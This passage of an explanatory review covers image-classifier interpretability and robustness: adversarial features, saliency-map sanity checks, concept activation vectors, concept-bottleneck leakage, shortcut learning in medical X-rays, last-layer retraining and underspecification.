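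Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are just bugs, and constructed examples that fool one network but not others. Networks trained on these did not learn to classify normal images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples exploit useful features, but that fixing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many fragile features are small parts of patterns people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on altered images with random new labels, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that robust networks use. It classified 21–23% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, about twice the rate of guessing, so some fragile features do occur together with robust ones. When the labels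 were changed by a fixed rule instead, accuracy was only 11–14%. This result is hard to interpret because the robust features in that version lead the network towards wrong answers.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how many adversarial examples exploit predictive features. The researchers attacked one ResNet-50 and showed the altered images to four others with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. If an alteration changes a feature that is useful for the task, the other networks should also respond. Their responses were scored from 0, for no change in output, to about 1, for a change as large as the usual difference between images of the two classes. The last column of the table shows how many successful attacks scored below 0.1.

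| Largest change to any colour value (out of 255) | Images still classified correctly | Successful attacks that other networks barely responded to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful attacks thus mostly exploit a weakness of one particular network, while larger ones almost always change something that other networks also use. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with seemingly mislabelled images and got accuracies of 62.0% with random new labels and 33.4% with fixed label changes. When they used alterations designed not to affect other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing, as Nakkiran had found.

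The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If only the attacked network had learned some useful feature, an attack on that feature would look like a bug. But alterations designed not to affect other networks were also easy to undo. Small rotations, crops and colour changes like those used in training returned about 86% of these images to their correct class, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong class about 95% of the time.

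## Can explanations built from features show a user what a decision rested on?

To find out which cues or units a network depends on, researchers need many images and often access to its activations. Someone who wants to know why a network classified one photograph as a car usually has only a software-generated explanation. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter to a class score. A synthetic image shows what strongly activates a unit. A concept activation vector measures how a score responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. Some networks compute their answers from named concepts or stored examples, which also serve as the explanation.

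### Matching outputs and matching steps

Suppose every car in a set of test photographs stands on asphalt, and none of the other photographs show asphalt. A network answers "car" whenever it detects asphalt, but someone claims that it detects wheels. This explanation predicts every answer correctly but is false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own on a given distribution of data.

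A photograph of a car on grass would expose the false explanation. But two procedures can give the same output for every possible input and still take different steps, and nobody could tell them apart without looking inside the network. Suppose a network adds its evidence from wheels, windows and lettering as (1 + 1) + 0, and an explanation adds it as 1 + (1 + 0). Both reach a total of 2, but the network's intermediate result is 2 and the explanation's is 1.

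A printout of all the weights would match every step without helping anyone understand the network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, meaning that a good explanation is much shorter than what it explains. A saliency map doesn't predict intermediate activations, so it can't meet the stricter standard, but it can still be right or wrong about how the output depends on the pixels.

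### How saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x of a class score S. Backpropagation computes it as in training, but continues down to the pixels. A bright spot means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Another common map multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. If the score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the image is (0.1, 0.9), the gradient is (3, 1) and the product is (0.3, 0.9). Both maps are correct. The gradient is larger for the first pixel because the score is more sensitive to it, while the product is larger for the second because that pixel contributes more to the current score.

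If black has the value 0, the product is zero for a perfectly black tyre, however much the network depends on the tyre. Integrated Gradients also gives the tyre a score of zero when its path starts from a black image.

Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM produces a coarse map of regions from the activation maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each map to get a weight αₖ, then computes ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ) at every position. If two maps have weights 2 and −1, a position with activations 3 and 4 gets 6 − 4 = 2, and a position with activations 1 and 4 gets 0 because 2 − 4 = −2 is negative.

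Other methods change the image itself, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) presents methods that search for the regions whose removal changes the prediction most.

### Maps of networks that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If a map explains a trained network's decision, it should change when the training is undone. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layer to the first, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

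The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. The Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and so did the maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by GradCAM maps. A bird remained visible after several stages of randomization in the maps from Integrated Gradients and from the product of gradient and input, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became scrambled almost immediately.

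In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A small example shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. An arbitrary filter, (0.5, −1, 0.3), slides along a row of six pixels, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Wherever three neighbouring pixels are equal, the weighted sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Only the patch (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) gives a positive sum. If the score is the sum of the responses, its gradient with respect to the pixels is (0, 0.5, −1, 0.3, 0, 0), which is nonzero only around the edge.

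A map may therefore look plausible without reflecting how the network decided. People expect an explanation of the answer "bird" to outline the bird, and they would see an outline even if the network were untrained or there were no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias for this reason. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which Guided Backpropagation and the reconstruction method of Zeiler and Fergus both seem to recover part of the input image, under certain conditions even with random weights. Zeiler and Fergus also checked their reconstructions by covering parts of the images, so their evidence did not rest on appearance alone.

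### Replies from defenders of saliency maps

A picture of a single digit contains nothing to highlight but the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, every image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes, here the espresso. After a ResNet-18 was trained on this task, its maps from both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso. Before this training, and with random weights, the maps marked both photographs.

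Guided Backpropagation's maps can therefore depend on the network's weights, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws the same conclusion. But this is little help to someone with a photograph of one bird in the centre. If the maps from the trained and untrained networks look alike for that photograph, the map shows nothing about what the network learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test. The usual measure of similarity depends on the covariance of two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noise, so noisy maps seem to change as they should. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. For example, if the lower layers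 do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can either, so the lake should remain blank in the map.

When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient, the product of gradient and input, and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers according to each unit's contribution. This is good evidence that these maps often mark regions that matter, but weaker evidence that they reflect what the network learned, because important regions usually contain the object, and an edge detector might find many of them too.

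*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified produce maps that change when the weights are randomised. Researchers still use the test, but sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a map of noise would have changed just as much.

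### Synthetic images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered an Inception-V1 so that activation maximisation produced arbitrary images for its units, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They concluded that a regulator can't rely on such images to audit a network that someone else trained.

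Most networks do not contain such tricks, so the more important test used an unaltered Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class from its output unit and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and higher in the last third. In most layers, a synthetic cat therefore resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The image may show what the output unit responds to, but the network computes that response differently than it does for a real cat.

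Even a perfect synthetic image doesn't show how a unit responds to other images. Suppose one unit's activation is x, the amount of fur in an image from 0 to 1, and another's is x¹⁰. Both have their maximum at 1 and their minimum at 0, so they could have the same synthetic images. But at x = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a better prediction of the activations for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint.

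This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the images usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful for exploring a network, but they recommend combining them with real photographs and advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

### Concept activation vectors

Saliency maps leave the user to work out what it is about the marked pixels that matters. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method called TCAV that starts from the concept instead. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects some striped images and some others. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in a layer l, and the concept activation vector v is the direction, with length 1, that points towards the striped side. The sensitivity of class k to the concept for an image x is the directional derivative

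S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations in layer l and h computes the score for class k from them. With two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A small step towards "striped" would therefore raise the score. The TCAV score, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it, is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

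This score does not measure how much the concept matters, since it would be 0.8 whether the 80 sensitivities were 0.001 or 10. *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV uses only the signs because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large derivative. It adds that even a large derivative does not measure the concept's role in the decision. In the earlier example of a capped score for "car", the gradient was zero although the network used both wheels and windows.

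A concept vector may also encode more than the concept it is named after. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, built an artificial dataset of coloured and patterned shapes and varied how often red appeared with triangles. As the association grew, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" received higher TCAV scores for the class of striped triangles, even though that class has no particular colour. The vectors also depended on where the concept appeared in the example images. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the vectors for "striped" from two layers were inconsistent, so the result of a TCAV test can depend on the layer.

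A single vector for a concept, such as an average, can also hide variation within the concept and overlap with other concepts. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, computed a separate vector for each image and examined how the vectors clustered. Near and distant cars could form separate clusters, while the clusters for cars, buses and trucks overlapped.

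### Networks that decide through concepts or prototypes

All these methods explain a network after training, whereas a concept-bottleneck network has the explanation built in. Its first part turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "wheels" and "wings", and its second part computes the class from those scores alone. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the classes. A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples it stored during training, then adds up the similarities, so the explanation for a bird might be that its beak looks like the beak in another photograph.

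The last step of such an explanation is faithful by design, since the class depends only on the scores. But the scores may not mean what their names suggest. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, critics have found that these designs leak "non-semantic information", meaning information the named concepts do not cover.

Suppose a network has to separate cars from lorries, and its only concept is "wheels". Both have wheels, so the correct concept score is 1 for both and the task should be impossible. But if the network gives cars a score of 0.95 and lorries 0.85, the second part can separate them perfectly with a cut-off of 0.9. Training encourages this because, with cross-entropy and equal numbers of both vehicles, the inexact scores add only about 0.11 to the average concept loss, while the class loss can fall from 0.69 to nearly zero. The user sees "wheels: yes" in both cases and can't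 tell why the answers differ. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak and reduce this network to guessing, so comparing accuracy before and after rounding is a simple test for leakage.

Prototypes have a similar weakness. A user who sees two beaks side by side may assume that the network matched their shapes, when it matched their colour or the blurred background behind them.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

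Explanations have exposed faults in classifiers. One method, LIME, hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. It showed that an Inception-V3 classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone who sees the snow highlighted can recognise the mistake, but many faults are less obvious.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained convolutional networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To plant faults, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes made it switch to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

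The table compares saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
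| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag in faulty networks, but they marked it nearly as clearly in sound networks that ignored it. For dogs, the gradient even matched the tag better in the sound network. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a fault. If the images an engineer inspects have no tag, the maps can't highlight it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

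TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. TCAV can thus confirm that a network relies on a visible feature the user already suspects, but it is unlikely to reveal one the user hasn't thought to test.

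They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
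| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still raised some doubt, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the fault is unknown, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. But a measurable difference between the explanations of faulty and sound networks helps users only if they can see it, and most users have no sound network for comparison. Looking at many explanations together may be more promising. Mikriukov and colleagues describe SpRAy, a method that groups saliency maps from a whole dataset so that a user could notice a recurring odd pattern.

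### Explanations for unfamiliar inputs

Sparse autoencoders and concept vectors are fitted to data, so they may fit badly when the inputs change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied this for sparse autoencoders and a related method, transcoders. If the activations lie along one direction in training and along another, 30 degrees away, on new inputs, an explainer fitted only to the first direction captures just 75% (cos² 30°) of the new activations' squared length.

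Lim and colleagues call the mismatch between the old and new directions the faithfulness gap. In a small fully connected network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew steadily as they moved the inputs further from the training distribution. They also tested three language models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on unfamiliar text. None of their networks was convolutional. The geometric argument doesn't depend on the architecture, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in image classifiers.

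On the language models, Lim and colleagues compared the original explainers with versions they had realigned to the new text. They measured how much the output changed when they removed the 32 features that each explainer ranked highest. For a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts designed to cause hallucinations, realignment raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96. For a Llama autoencoder on the same kind of prompts, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. When they rotated the GPT-2 transcoder's directions to close the gap completely, without refitting them to the new activations, the measure fell to 0.44. An explainer can therefore cover the directions that a network uses on new inputs and still be wrong about which features affect the output.

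## Why do the decisions fail when the images change?

A network can fail on new images for two reasons, which need different repairs. First, a unit or direction can stop responding properly to its feature, for example when a new camera takes blurrier pictures. Second, the detector can still work while its feature no longer predicts the label. For example, a network that has learned to associate snow with wolves may label a husky in snow as a wolf, even though its snow detector responded correctly. This second failure happens because training strengthens any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the correlation will last.

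### A hospital marker and a sign of disease

Suppose a network has to decide from X-rays whether patients have a disease, and half of them do. One of its detectors responds to a marker that some hospital staff place on their X-rays, and agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of the training cases. Another responds to a real sign of the disease and agrees with the diagnosis in 80%. The two detectors make their errors independently. Let m and s be their responses, each 1 for "disease" and −1 for "healthy". The marker changes the odds of disease by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the sign by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

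log odds of disease = m ln 9 + s ln 4 ≈ 2.20m + 1.39s

These are the best weights for the readout, and training with cross-entropy on enough cases leads to them. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the network follows the marker whenever the two detectors disagree, so it is right in 90% of cases, as often as it would be with the marker alone. The sign affects only the network's confidence, which is 97% when the detectors agree and 69% when they disagree.

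The table shows what happens when other hospitals use the network. The last column is for a new readout, fitted to cases in which the marker agrees with the diagnosis only half the time. This readout has a weight of ln 1 = 0 for the marker and ln 4 for the sign.

| Hospital | Marker agrees with diagnosis | Sign detector agrees with diagnosis | Accuracy, original readout | Accuracy, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
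| Training hospital | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Marker uninformative | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Marker reversed | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Sign detector fails | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Marker uninformative and sign detector fails | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Resetting the readout brings accuracy back to 80% wherever the sign detector works, but lowers it by ten percentage points in the training hospital. A fall to 50% doesn't by itself show whether the sign detector has failed, because the original network scores the same either way. If the marker remains reliable, a detector failure doesn't lower accuracy, so nobody would notice it.

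Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on features like the marker. The network follows a rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from other sources.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a 121-layer convolutional network on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

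The network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. The one trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than where it was trained. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

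The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without that label came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

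| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals, but their results in Indiana were no better and probably worse. The Indiana figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Even so, the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one. The training sets differed only in how the cases were distributed, so this is good evidence that a broken correlation caused the gap.

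A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not remove the shortcut. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment or image compression leave traces throughout the image.

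Using a network only where it was trained doesn't solve the problem either. Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and another network could tell the two groups of patients apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital but are useless for diagnosing untreated patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well everywhere, yet miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated.

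### Shortcuts for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these groups took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly.

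DeGrave and colleagues built one dataset from 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. They built a second from two collections in the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. They describe this as losing half of the performance, which is roughly correct when measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

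The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19. This suggests that the gap did not arise because the networks had learned real signs of the disease that many of the Spanish patients lacked. Smaller networks also performed no better.

They also tested one shortcut directly. They took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped the letters that mark left or right. The swap raised the negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive X-ray's probability fell only from over 99.99% to 98.8%, so the network must have had other evidence for that answer. In both X-rays, swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

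Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of patients' shoulders influenced the networks and differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. So part of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may also come from shortcuts.

### Backgrounds

Ordinary photographs have a similar problem, because objects tend to appear in typical places. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020), Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues placed cut-out objects from 27 categories on a white background, in a fitting scene or in an unfitting one. They showed each picture to 40 people for 32 milliseconds and tested residual networks with 6 to 152 layers on the same pictures.

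Both people and networks recognised objects better in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones. People did best with white backgrounds, but the networks did at least as well with fitting scenes as with white backgrounds, and the 6-layer network did better with fitting scenes. When the researchers added noise to the objects, accuracy fell moderately in fitting scenes and severely in unfitting ones, so the networks were using the scene as evidence. The difference between fitting and unfitting scenes was smaller in deeper networks.

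Some failures in unusual settings have causes other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a set of animal photographs on which CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, makes many errors. Earlier work had attributed the errors to the backgrounds, but the animals also appeared at unusual angles and sizes, and some species were easy to confuse. Errors caused by angle and size look more like detector failures than broken correlations, and changing the weight given to the background would not correct them.

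### Retraining only the readout

A network that fails because a correlation has broken may still contain the detectors it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, only 240 of 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions with different shares of matching backgrounds and reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey.

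| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background classified the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had detectors for the birds but gave the background too much weight.

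Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept every layer except the readout and trained a new readout on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where the network had to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on the celebrity photographs. The hospital example has the same trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. A leading method that retrains the whole network reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9% on the same two datasets, but it requires a group label for every training picture.

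These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and people, so the useful detectors may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in one half and something harder in the other. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new readout could still recover the harder half with high accuracy when that half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training pictures, the few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn features from which a new readout could recover the vehicles too.

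Retraining the readout helps less with images that disturb the detectors. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. Retraining the readout on a mixture of normal and stylised photographs raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same mixture gave 45.7%. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects in paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the new readout raised accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2%, almost as much as training the whole network did (27.6%). But most answers were still wrong in both cases, so the network probably did not learn the detectors it needed for these renditions from the training pictures.

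Retraining the readout can't help if the network never learned a detector for the right feature, or if that detector doesn't work on the new images. Retraining also requires images in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. If every COVID-19 image comes from one source and all the other images come from another, the existing data contain no such images. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that methods for weakening such associations fail when the association is perfect. Developers then have to collect new images.

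Developers must also balance the new set for every shortcut that matters. If they balance the hospital marker but not the patient's position, the new readout can rely on position instead. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

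### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the hospital example, the training data determine the best weights, so every well-trained readout fails in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a case in which the data don't determine a single best set of weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images. These networks may behave differently after a shift.

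Suppose two features always agree during training and both match the label in 90% of cases. A readout with weights w₁ and w₂ does equally well whenever w₁ + w₂ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step because their inputs are identical, so their difference stays fixed. If one network starts with the weights (0.5, 0) and another with (0, 0.5), they end at about (1.35, 0.85) and (0.85, 1.35). The two networks give identical answers in training and on any test set from the same source. At a hospital where the two features disagree, they give opposite answers only because their random starting weights were different.

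D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger convolutional network pretrained on a much larger set of images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
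|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

BiT coped far better with every change, but its copies still varied much more on altered images than on normal ones. A network's accuracy on normal images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. Averages also don't show all of the variation. On ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

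D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied significantly more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The predicted probabilities of two copies were about equally accurate on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in accuracy on the new one.

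To detect underspecification, developers have to test each trained network on the image changes likely to occur in use, because more test images from the same source won't reveal it. They have to repeat the tests after retraining, even if they haven't changed the data or the code.

### Shortcuts without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that networks trained without labels still learn shortcuts, even though a shortcut is a correlation with the label. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on the features of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions. All the positive X-rays and some of the negative ones came from an online collection, while the other negatives came from NIH.

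The classifier's accuracy on the test images was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but its accuracy on the online collection was 75.2%, and it gave a positive result for 40% of the images in that collection from patients without COVID-19. To see why, Kauffmann and colleagues traced which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, these parts included written annotations.

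They then trained classifiers on the features of several ResNet-50 networks. One task was to distinguish 8 kinds of truck, both in the original test images and in copies with a logo added to each. The other was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, first in all the test photographs and then only in those that also showed people. SimCLR, like Barlow Twins, learns by matching altered copies of the same photograph.

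| Training of the ResNet-50 | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, all photographs | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| CLIP (captions) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |

The losses are moderate and depend on the training task. Text in a picture often helps match the picture with its caption, which would explain why logos caused errors only in CLIP. Two crops of a photograph of an angler holding a fish are likely to share the angler, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match them without detecting the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method contributes more to these shortcuts than the data do. Their comparison suggests that the method has a strong influence, but it doesn't fully separate the method's effect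 from that of the data, because CLIP was also trained on different pictures.

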